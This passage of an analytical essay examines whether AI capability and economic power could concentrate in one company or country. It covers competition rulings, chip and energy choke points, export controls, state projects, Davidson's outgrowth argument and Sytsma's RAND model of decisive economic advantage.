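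The Microsoft case was closer. The CMA began asking questions in December 2023 because Microsoft seemed to have helped Altman return to OpenAI. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* concludes that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it, partly because OpenAI had come to rely on it less for computing. The CMA added that this finding did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics suspected government pressure to promote growth had affected the outcome.

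The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* found that Google's shares in Anthropic carried no votes and that its agreements to supply computing and distribute Anthropic's models were not exclusive. Google could advise Anthropic on major business issues, but the CMA found no sign that Google could steer the company.

These decisions support treating OpenAI and Anthropic as separate from their investors, at least under the terms the CMA examined. They are weaker evidence about how much the two companies depend on those investors, because merger law concerns who sets a company's commercial policy, and a supplier can have great power in an emergency without ever having set that policy.

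### Buying a company or hiring its leaders

A large company can also remove a potential competitor by hiring the people who run it. In March 2024, the head of the AI start-up Inflection joined Microsoft to lead its consumer AI division, and much of his team followed. Amazon hired the chief executive of Adept that June. In August, Google rehired a former researcher from Character.AI to help lead work on its Gemini models, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. All three start-ups survived but lost the leaders most likely to turn them into frontier developers.

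Merger law can apply to hiring deals. In September 2024 the CMA decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

Some recent acquisitions join different stages of the AI industry. In September 2026, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*, 2026). Hugging Face runs the best-known website for sharing open-weight models, where followers publish their work and customers find it. Nvidia could favour models that run best on its own chips, but it has a strong reason to keep the site open, since every company that runs an open-weight model needs chips. If Nvidia did restrict access, anyone with a copy of a model's weights could upload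 them elsewhere, provided the licence allowed it.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor could do more to divide the market. Cursor's editor let programmers choose among models from competing developers. SpaceX also owns xAI, so the purchase gives one frontier developer a popular product and its user data. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. Programmers would lose some of their choice even though no developers had merged with each other. If other developers respond to acquisitions in the same way, customers may have to choose between closed families of products.

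### New developers and cloud companies' own models

Cloud companies also build their own models, including Google's Gemini, Amazon's Nova and Microsoft's Phi, a family of smaller models. According to the FTC, one company told its staff that its partnership was a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. The October 2025 agreement described by Microsoft (2025) also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If Microsoft and Amazon succeed, there will be more frontier developers, but the new ones will already own much of the world's computing power.

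People also leave large developers to start new ones. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, its former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Both companies raised billions of dollars before they had much to sell, which suggests that money was not the main obstacle to entry. Keeping staff may be harder, since several of Thinking Machines' founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

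A new AI company can still depend on established ones. A start-up that rents Google's chips and raises money from Nvidia adds another group of researchers with its own models, but the supply of computing remains as concentrated as before.

### Choke points in chips and electricity

AI developers can choose among cloud providers, but those providers have fewer chip suppliers to choose from. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the main alternatives in the United States are Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Anthropic uses more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the leading chips in all three families, so a developer that uses all three can still depend on one manufacturer.

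TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. AI chips also need fast memory, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

These suppliers would not normally want one AI developer to win. Nvidia can charge high prices partly because many companies compete for its chips, and a single surviving developer could bargain for lower prices. But when there aren't enough chips, the suppliers have to decide who gets them. If one developer pays in advance for 60% of next year's output, its competitors have to share the other 40%, even if they later offer more. If a war or blockade closed Taiwan's chip factories, developers would have only the chips they already owned, which would favour whoever had the most.

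Electricity is harder for one company to control, because many firms generate it. But a single developer now needs a great deal of it. Drawing 5 gigawatts all year would use about 44 terawatt-hours, around 1% of American electricity consumption. New data centres may wait years for a grid connection, and only a few companies make the large gas turbines that could power them off the grid. Developers that already have sites and connections can therefore expand sooner than newcomers.

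The shortages also differ between countries. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but its developers have much less access to advanced chips.

### How export controls affect who can compete

In October 2022, the US government restricted the sale of advanced AI chips, and the equipment used to make them, to China. It can also block many sales by foreign companies, because their products rely on American technology. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China.

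US export controls on advanced chips have made it harder for Chinese developers to train larger models and to run many copies, though they still build strong models. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban, not a lack of money. So in the short run the controls concentrate AI capacity in the United States and countries it approves of.

In the long run, export controls on advanced chips could spread power instead of concentrating it. China has responded to them by spending heavily on its own chip industry, where Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures them. If that industry catches up, the world will have two supply chains for advanced chips, and no government will be able to cut off every developer. If it doesn't, China may fall further behind with each generation of chips.

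American export policy has also changed too often to assume the current gap is permanent. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced limits on chip exports to most countries, and the Trump administration dropped them that May. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Such decisions can change the balance between countries faster than developers can design better models.

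### State-backed projects

State funding doesn't always create independent AI developers. Abu Dhabi's state-backed investment firm MGX has invested in xAI and is a partner in Stargate, a project with OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to build data centres in the United States with an initial $100 billion. The United Arab Emirates also plans a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus of its own, and Saudi Arabia set up a state-owned AI company, Humain, in 2025. These projects spread the ownership and location of data centres more than they spread control, because both countries rely on American chips and the US government can slow their plans by withholding export licences.

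China has more of the parts needed for an independent industry. In 2024 the state set up its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion). The fund supports suppliers that many Chinese developers can use. Those developers still compete fiercely in business, but the Communist Party could direct all of them if it chose, so they may amount to a single actor for strategic purposes.

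Europe has an essential supplier in ASML but less computing power. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, less than a quarter of what Anthropic has since promised to spend with Amazon. Later in 2025, ASML became the largest shareholder in Mistral, the leading French developer. The stake gives Mistral a wealthy European backer, but not priority for the chips that ASML's customers make.

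The American government has mostly supported several companies at once. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In August, the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, the main American company trying to compete with TSMC in making advanced chips. This support strengthens the United States relative to other countries without favoring one American AI developer over the others.

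### Proposals for one national project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States build AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Supporters think a single project could pool scarce chips and better protect its secrets. If it gained a larger lead over China, it might also be able to spend more time on safety.

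Pooling compute would help, but perhaps less than it seems. Suppose five American developers and a Chinese competitor all have equal compute, and the five Americans combine theirs. Their joint project then has five times the competitor's compute. If software improves tenfold a year and the competitor's compute triples every year, the earlier catch-up formula gives a delay of ln(5) / ln(30) years, or just under six months. The delay would be longer if the project kept its discoveries secret, and shorter if the merger caused months of confusion.

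In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argue that centralising western AGI development in one project would probably be a mistake. They are unsure it would improve security, because such an important project would also attract more determined spies. They are also unsure it would slow the race, since China might respond by speeding up. They worry most that it would concentrate power by removing competition between American developers, and that a small group might then misuse the project.

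A government could get some of the benefits without a merger by imposing the same security rules on all developers, paying for better protection, or reserving computing power for safety research. Several companies could still check one another's claims and serve one another's customers, but they would not pool their chips.

Waiting also has some value, because merging AI companies is easier than separating them. A government that feared it was about to lose a race could order five companies to combine. A later government that wanted to restore competition would then have to divide up their staff, chips and best models, possibly against the wishes of whoever ran the project.

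## Whether one country or company could outgrow the rest of the world

A country that leads in AI might come to dominate without merging its companies or attacking anyone, just because its economy keeps growing faster than the others. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson tentatively argues that explosive growth could concentrate power until one country produced more than 99% of world output. If he is right, broad automation could undo the balance of power it is supposed to preserve. His argument covers only the economics, not whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

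### When growth makes a lead wider

If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative size never changes. An American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times the size. But if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, the larger economy pulls away. Davidson illustrates this with *hyperbolic growth*:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is output at the start and *t* is time in years. The growth rate is a constant, *k*, times current output, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. The table uses *k* = 0.01 and two economies with starting outputs of 2 and 1.

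| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 | 98% |

The formula makes the larger economy infinite in year 50, which is impossible, so it must stop applying before then. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) describes a case in which researchers extended a hyperbola for world population and got a "Doomsday" in 2026, but population growth had begun to slow by the 1970s. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) discusses a similar formula for AI research, whose inventors treat infinite progress as the point where the model breaks down. One reason such a formula can break down is that each round of feedback takes some minimum time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that with such a delay, growth can keep accelerating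 without ever becoming infinite.

Davidson's argument works even if growth stays finite. If two countries follow the same growth path, the smaller one reaches each level of output a fixed number of years after the larger one. At 3% annual growth, an economy that starts 50% larger is about 14 years ahead. If both economies later double every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the larger economy becomes 128 times the size of the smaller one.

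Davidson expects growth to accelerate because AI would let a country turn output into labour. Today a factory owner can buy more machines but can't manufacture more workers. Once AI does both mental and physical work, extra output can pay for more AI systems and robots, which produce more output. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson found that world growth had accelerated greatly over 10,000 years, although growth per person in the leading countries had been steady for the last 150. His explanation was that extra output used to support more people, whose ideas raised output further, until richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore that loop. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

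Fast growth alone doesn't widen a lead. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its physical output roughly every year, based on official data on what 402 American industries buy from one another. At that rate, a country that began two years before an otherwise equal rival would be producing four times as much when the rival started. If the rival then doubled its output every year too, the ratio would stay at four. It would keep rising only if growth kept accelerating or something held the rival back.

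### The need for more than half of world output

Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. In the simplest version of the argument, which leaves out trade, the country that starts out largest eventually outgrows the others. With trade, the largest country can still fall behind. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else continued, the others would form an economy three times its size and outgrow it.

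Davidson thinks the leader in AI might outgrow the rest of the world. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from about 1% to 8%. If the American economy grew eightfold relative to the others, the ratio of its output to theirs would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the United States would produce 73% of the world total. China's ratio would go from 1:4 to 8:4, giving it 67%. On Davidson's figures, the United States and its main allies already produce about 50.5% of world output between them, but they would lose that majority if Canada, with 2%, decided to trade with the other side.

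The next objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Without ASML's machines, for instance, American companies would have to rediscover decades of Dutch engineering before they could make more advanced chips. Davidson replies that if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. If its economy doubled every year, or even every week, the leader would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to negotiate terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

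This reply assumes that both sides lose about equally. Suppose the leader produces 60 units and the rest of the world 40. If each side's output falls to a third, the leader still produces 60% of the total. But if the leader's output falls to 20 and the others' falls only to 30, the leader's share drops to 40%, and the others can outgrow it. A leader in AI that depended on foreign factories might well lose a larger share of its output than the countries that owned those factories.

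### Why diffusion is the most serious objection

Davidson is most worried about *technological diffusion*, the spread of technology from its developers to others through sale, copying or theft. He finds it hard to say how strong this effect would be after AI had automated most work, or how much effort it would take to block it.

A leading country or company would find it very hard to stop some of its technology from spreading to rivals. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, even the published graph of how performance improved with more computation helped others build similar systems. Customers abroad can train their own models on the outputs of the models they rent. And if a company sells robots or phones around the world, somebody will take one apart to learn how it works.

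The larger difficulty is that companies profit from spreading their technology. Suppose an American company can earn $10 billion by selling robot designs to a German one. The sale makes both companies richer, but German engineers also learn how to make better robots, which reduces America's future share of the world economy. The American company has no reason to take that into account. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to forbid many sales that made the country richer. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* describes a nearly opposite policy, in which the United States seeks dominance partly by exporting its technology.

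Davidson also expects diffusion because, even if the United States led in AI, most of the world's factories, machines, raw materials and manual workers would be elsewhere. AI labour is worth most when combined with these, so American AI companies would compete to sell it abroad. An American AI system might direct workers in a German factory to build advanced robots, which would then build the next generation in Germany too. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States by default. A ban on selling AI services abroad would cost American companies much of their revenue and could drive their customers to Chinese competitors.

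Production in Germany doesn't guarantee German power. If one American company were the only supplier of AI, it could charge enough to keep most of the gains, then use the money to buy the factories. It could also train its systems to refuse to help foreign companies copy the technology. If several suppliers competed, the factories' owners might keep most of the gains instead. In either case, the German government could tax production on its territory. The number of competing AI developers therefore affects the balance of power between countries as well as between companies.

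Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power in the country might make that effort. An alliance of democracies that wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries might also make it, by going beyond existing export controls on chips.

Davidson's last objection is that members of such an alliance might worry about what the others would do next. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doesn't find the objection very strong, because a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and if the winner is a single country, its government can stop half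 the economy from breaking away. The first reason seems weaker, since allies with similar political systems have often fallen out over trade.

### What the industrial revolution suggests

The nearest historical precedent shows that size alone doesn't decide who pulls ahead. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Share of the World's GDP, 1CE* estimates that China and India together produced half of world output until the early nineteenth century. A much smaller country industrialised first, though the hyperbolic formula would have had China and India outgrow everyone else. China's share fell from a third in 1820 to a twentieth in 1952, according to figures by the economist Angus Maddison that Silicon Canals reproduces. War and political collapse account for part of that fall, but it shows how far a large economy can fall behind when it doesn't adopt new technology.

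Britain's rise gives only limited support to Davidson's argument. It took four centuries and ended at about 8% of world output, far short of half. Broadberry (2022) estimates in *British Economic Growth and Development* that British output per person grew by 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, enough to double it in about 144 years. This slow growth gave other countries plenty of time to copy steam engines and textile machinery. By 1900 the American economy was considerably larger than Britain's. An AI leader whose economy doubled every year would give its rivals much less time.

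Later followers have also caught up quickly. Japan after 1950 and China after 1980 grew several times as fast as the United States, mostly by adopting existing technology. A country whose income per person grows by 7% a year, while the leader's grows by 2%, doubles its income relative to the leader's in about 14 years. In *Technology and Economic Development*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) likewise model companies behind the frontier as able to adopt its techniques rapidly. They attribute slow adoption to weak education, poor management, barriers to new technology, and techniques that don't suit local needs.

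Many poor countries never caught up with rich ones. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) estimates that British income per person was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today. The essay predicts that AI will widen such gaps at first, partly because automation saves less where wages are low. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves an employer $15,000 if it replaces a worker paid $65,000 in Seattle, but loses the employer $48,000 if it replaces a worker paid $2,000 in Malawi. In the essay's model, if poor countries adopt AI in production ten years after rich ones, their average income after 25 years is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay.

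Early use of AI shows a similar pattern. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that people in Singapore used Claude at 4.6 times the rate their share of the population would predict, and people in Nigeria at only 0.2 times. This measures one company's product, and chatting with an AI is much cheaper than automating a factory. Still, along with the history, it suggests that diffusion would protect Germany or South Korea far better than Mali. In the precedents, a group of rich countries pulls away from the rest much more clearly than any single country does.

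### Seizing resources in space

A country could also increase its share of the world economy by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest could in principle produce far more than everyone on Earth combined, unless it ran short of raw materials.

Space might not change the balance. If a country with 60% of world output launched 60% of the spacecraft and claimed 60% of the energy, its share would stay the same. Its share would grow only if arriving first gave it an advantage, for example because early equipment could build more equipment and occupy the best sites. Davidson leaves open whether there would be such an advantage. Other countries might also recognise the stakes and resist. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids national claims to territory in space, but it would restrain a dominant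 country only if others could enforce it.

Davidson thinks space could matter even without a first-mover advantage, because it could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose superior technology gives one country 90% of world output. Eventually it runs out of new technology to discover, others copy what it has, and its share falls. But if it has meanwhile taken 90% of the solar system's resources, the others can match its technology and still have only a tenth of the energy. Space is therefore most useful to a country that has already kept its technology from spreading for a while.

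### Whether one company could do it

Davidson thinks it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might gain one by being the first to automate AI research, then securing its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable laws or sabotaging competitors. AI would soon do far more mental work than people, so the company would control almost all mental work.

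A company with the leading AI would still need factories, robots and power stations. Davidson estimates the world's productive physical capital at roughly $400 trillion, four times annual world output, so the company couldn't just buy more than half. It would have to build capital that could reproduce itself before a competitor matched its AI. He generously assumes that it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months to multiply it.

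| Time for capital to double | Company's capital after nine months |
|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion |
| 2 months | $23 trillion |
| 3 months | $8 trillion |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion |

Only monthly doubling gets the company past $400 trillion in time. With yearly doubling it would need almost nine years, even if everyone else stopped investing. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate that robot factories built with current physical technology could reproduce themselves about once a year, which agrees with Binder's figure. Binder expects the start to be slower than that, because the world has few autonomous robots and too few machine tools to build them. In his simulation, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

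A company has one advantage over a country. Its managers can refuse any sale that would help others catch up, whereas a government has to stop thousands of separate firms from making such sales. But the company would also have to keep a government from intervening while it built enough industry to threaten that government.

After publishing the essay, Davidson added a note that made the company's chances look better. He had based the doubling time on the first AI able to do all human work. He now thought he should have based it on AI at the end of a software intelligence explosion, which would be much more capable and might design factories that reproduce much faster than once a year. The company would also have to outgrow the rest of the world before the others' AI caught up, because they would then have similar AI and far more factories, and would learn more from building the next generation.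 In the discussion that followed, he still expected the company to fail on the economics alone.

### Whether a small country with a head start could win

Kokotajlo thought Davidson had underestimated the leader. He argued that with a six-month lead in an intelligence explosion, China, or perhaps even a country as small as Israel, could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it. He drew on his 2019 essay, which argued that leaks and imitation happen at human speed. If the leader's technology advances 100 times faster than normal and German engineers take a year to copy a machine, their copy will be a century of normal progress out of date when they finish. Spying would also get harder, because few humans would know anything worth stealing.

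Davidson replied that the Germans could rent American AI if several companies were competing to sell it, or use somewhat worse Chinese AI. He added that if AI speeds up the design of new machines a hundredfold, it should also speed up copying them, since copiers start with more clues. Kokotajlo answered that AI six months behind would be far too slow at the height of an intelligence explosion. Davidson largely accepted this. He guessed that a six-month lead might then be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and agreed that Germany might be unable to keep up during that period.

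But he expected software progress to level off eventually, and the followers would then have AI almost as good as the leader's. If industrial growth continued for many years after that, they would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected software progress and industrial growth to overlap, so that the leader would already own more than half of the world's useful capital by the time its rivals had comparable AI.

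Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much the leader would need other companies. Davidson thought ASML could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and sell to the second-placed developer, so the leader would have to give ASML a large share of the gains or lose months rebuilding its technology. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI could get around this by buying ASML, hacking it, hiring its employees or outbidding it for parts. Davidson doubted that hacking would be enough, because ASML keeps important knowledge offline and in people's heads. He also asked why a whole country would win, since an AI company free to trade would do most of its business abroad. Unless the company merged with the government, Israel as a country would pull ahead only if the company outgrew the world by itself.

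This dispute depends more on how fast factories can reproduce than on how fast AI research moves. If physical capital doubles once a year, a six-month head start gives a country about 41% more than it would otherwise have, which is far too little for a country as small as Israel to overtake the rest of the world. If capital doubles every month, the same head start multiplies it by 64. Israel produces roughly 0.5% of world output. If it had a similar share of physical capital and the rest of the world stood still, it would need between seven and eight doublings to overtake everyone else, and six months would allow only six. Kokotajlo could reply that old factories would count for little in the new economy, so Israel would have less to overtake. But his scenario still requires factories to double about twelve times as fast as estimates based on current technology suggest.

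## A model of when an early lead lasts

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether followers could copy a leader's technology before the leader had built too much to overtake. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report by the economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, models this question mathematically. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, each made up of one or more countries. Sytsma defines a *decisive economic advantage* as a situation in which economic feedback widens an early lead until the follower can no longer catch up. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it doesn't include the power to coerce anyone.

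### Four gaps and how they change

The model tracks four gaps between the blocs.

- **Technology** is how productive each unit of labour is, whether a person or an AI does the work.
- **Deployment** is how much labour a bloc has per person, counting AI systems as well as people.
- **Hardware** is the chips, data centres and energy available to run AI.
- **Capital** is all other productive equipment and buildings.

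Sytsma measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Suppose the leader has nine AI workers per person, the follower has four, and an AI worker produces as much as a human one. The leader then has 10 units of labour per person and the follower has 5, so the deployment gap is 0.69.

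If *x*, *z* and *k* are the gaps in technology, deployment and capital, the gap in income per person is

*y* = *αk* + (1 − *α*)(*x* + *z*)

Here *α* is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. If capital adjusts quickly, *k* and *y* both equal *x* + *z*, so a leader with twice the follower's technology and twice its deployment has four times its income. If capital adjusts slowly, *k* changes by *δ*(*y* − *k*) a year, where *δ* is the share of capital that wears out annually.

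With *h* for the hardware gap, the other three gaps change each year by

Technology: *φ* + *λx* · *x* + *β* · min(*z*, *h*)

Deployment: *ξ* + *ρ* · *x* + *λz* · *z* − *τ* · max(*z* − *h*, 0)

Hardware: *ψ* + *μ* · *y* + *λh* · *h*

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| *φ*, *ξ*, *ψ* | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| *λx* | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
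| *λz* | Rate at which the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| *λh* | Rate at which the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| *β* | How much extra deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| *ρ* | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| *μ* | How much extra income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| *τ* | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
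| *δ* | Share of capital that wears out each year | 0.07 to 0.12 |

The most important number, *λx*, combines two effects: copying, which closes the technology gap, and the leader's use of better AI to improve its AI, which widens it. If copying is stronger, *λx* is negative. At −0.14, a fourfold lead in technology would shrink to twofold in about five years if nothing else affected it. If self-improvement is stronger, *λx* is positive, which is how the model represents a software intelligence explosion.

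The min and max terms limit deployment. When the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap, the leader doesn't have enough extra hardware to run all its extra AI, so only the part it can run improves its technology or adds to its income. Because the model compares gaps rather than each bloc's own needs, two blocs with plenty of chips could still count as short of hardware if one deployed more AI on the same number of chips.

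### Two loops that can widen a lead

A lead can widen even if *λx* is negative and each gap would close on its own. In one loop, which Sytsma calls the *development flywheel*, wide use of AI produces experience that improves the technology, and better technology leads to wider use.

Once the head start is over and while hardware is plentiful, the technology gap grows if learning (*β* · *z*) outweighs copying. The deployment gap grows if the pull of better technology (*ρ* · *x*) outweighs the follower's own adoption. Both can happen together only if

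*βρ* > *λx* · *λz*

In the other loop, the leader spends its extra income on hardware, runs more AI, learns from it and earns more. Sytsma calls this a *hardware moat*. It operates when hardware limits deployment, and if capital adjusts quickly the lead widens when

*βμ* > *λx*(*λh* + *μ*)

Sytsma illustrates the model with several invented cases, three of which have a negative *λx*. For each loop, the table compares the strength of the feedback with that of the forces that close the gaps.

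| Case | Learning loop | Hardware loop | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 against 0.0625 | 0.0005 against 0.06 | Disappears quickly |
| Stable gap | 0.08 against 0.0225 | 0.01 against 0.015 | Lasts for decades without running away |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 against 0.04 | 0.09 against 0.02 | Keeps widening |

In the flywheel case, *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9, and *λx* and *λz* are both −0.2. With unlimited hardware, the logarithmic gaps would double about once a year, so a twofold lead would become fourfold in one year and sixteenfold in two. When hardware limits deployment, the follower still doesn't catch up, but each doubling takes about four and a half years.

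The stable gap passes the test for the learning loop but not the one for the hardware loop. Hardware limits deployment in this case, so the lead eventually shrinks, but a fourfold lead would take about 30 years to fall to twofold. A lead can therefore matter for a generation without meeting the definition of a decisive economic advantage.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameter values drawn at random from ranges he had chosen. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, after which the advantage faded, and ran the model with both fast and slow capital. He counted how many runs would eventually converge and how many reached a hundredfold gap in income per person within 20 years.

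| Head start | Converge, fast capital | Converge, slow capital | Hundredfold gap, fast capital | Hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

In all, 2,024 runs reached a hundredfold gap. To open that gap from an equal start, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years. If the blocs had equal populations, a leader that far ahead that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire output.

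A longer head start barely changes how many runs converge, because convergence depends on the feedbacks, not the size of the initial lead. But it makes diverging runs reach a hundredfold gap sooner. The longest head start is a generous assumption, because with average draws and fast capital, two years at full strength would make the leader more than seven times as rich as the follower even without any feedback.

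Another 1,132 runs diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap. After 20 years the leader in these runs was about 30% richer on average, so divergence in the model often produces only a small gap within two decades. Few runs ended up between these extremes, and lowering the threshold from a hundredfold to fiftyfold adds only about one percentage point to the share of runs that reach it.

This pattern comes partly from the equations. Each time the logarithmic gap doubles, the ratio between the blocs squares, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold, then 16-fold, then 256-fold. A runaway lead therefore soon passes any threshold. Sytsma notes that if copying became faster as the gap widened, a runaway lead could settle at a very large but finite size.

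Of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive *λx*. The hardware loop produced the gap in 80 of the others. The learning loop alone produced it in only 2, because a leader that deploys AI quickly soon runs short of hardware. In a shorter article also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

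### What a late response achieves

Sytsma also tested what would happen if the follower waited to respond until the leader was five times as rich. One response, *full-stack denial*, slows the leader's technology and restricts its hardware, for example by cutting off advanced chips and other supplies. Another, *ecosystem containment*, limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI, through technical standards or rules on government purchases. He applied weak, medium and strong versions of each to the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap.

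| Response at a fivefold gap | Strength | Hundredfold gap avoided, self-reinforcing technology | Hundredfold gap avoided, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3% | 30% |
| | Medium | 6% | 68% |
| | Strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19% |

The right-hand column comes from only about 82 runs, so a single run changes a result by more than a percentage point. A follower that avoided a hundredfold gap within 20 years may still have been ten or twenty times poorer than the leader.

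The poor results against self-reinforcing technology depend partly on how strong Sytsma made the response. Strong denial lowers *λx* by 0.06, while the positive values in his range go up to 0.50, so it would make *λx* negative in only about 12% of positive draws if they were evenly spread. A response that lowered *λx* by 0.3 might do much better, though we can't tell from the model whether a follower could manage that.

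Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time if the follower acted early. The other runs support the conclusion less clearly. In those, strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points he tried, and at a fivefold gap it prevented about three times as many hundredfold gaps as weak denial.

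The model also doesn't explain how a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income per person could cut off the leader's supplies. The bloc might be able to if it controlled something essential, such as the most advanced chip factories. But in the simulations, the follower loses nothing by doing this, and the leader doesn't retaliate.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma presents the simulations as a way to explore assumptions, not as a forecast, so the results should not be read as a 51% chance of a hundredfold gap. He drew each input evenly from its range, which made a value near the edge as likely as one in the middle, and he treated the inputs as unrelated to one another.

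The range for *λx* has the greatest effect. It runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the draws are positive. A positive *λx* means that technology is self-reinforcing, and given the other ranges, it always makes the model diverge. The 4,000 runs should include about 2,500 positive draws and 1,500 negative ones. On those figures, about 78% of the runs with a positive *λx* reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others, more than half of which converged.

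A different mix of draws would greatly change the overall result. The table holds those two rates fixed and changes only how often technology is self-reinforcing.

| Draws with self-reinforcing technology | Runs that reach a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 62.5%, as in Sytsma's range | 51% |

Someone who doubts that self-improvement would outpace copying can therefore accept the whole model and still expect extreme divergence to be rare. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development, represents self-improvement and copying separately, which makes it easier to compare each assumption with evidence. Each side's research speeds up as its own capability grows, while copying closes a fixed fraction of the gap between them every month.

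The upper limit of 0.50 has a weak basis. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software improve four times as fast and that an eighth of the extra progress stays with the leader, so the technology gap between the blocs widens by about 0.5 a year. But *λx* multiplies the existing gap, so a value of 0.50 produces that rate only when the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good as the other bloc's. The gap widens more slowly than his estimate implies when the lead is smaller, and faster when it is larger.

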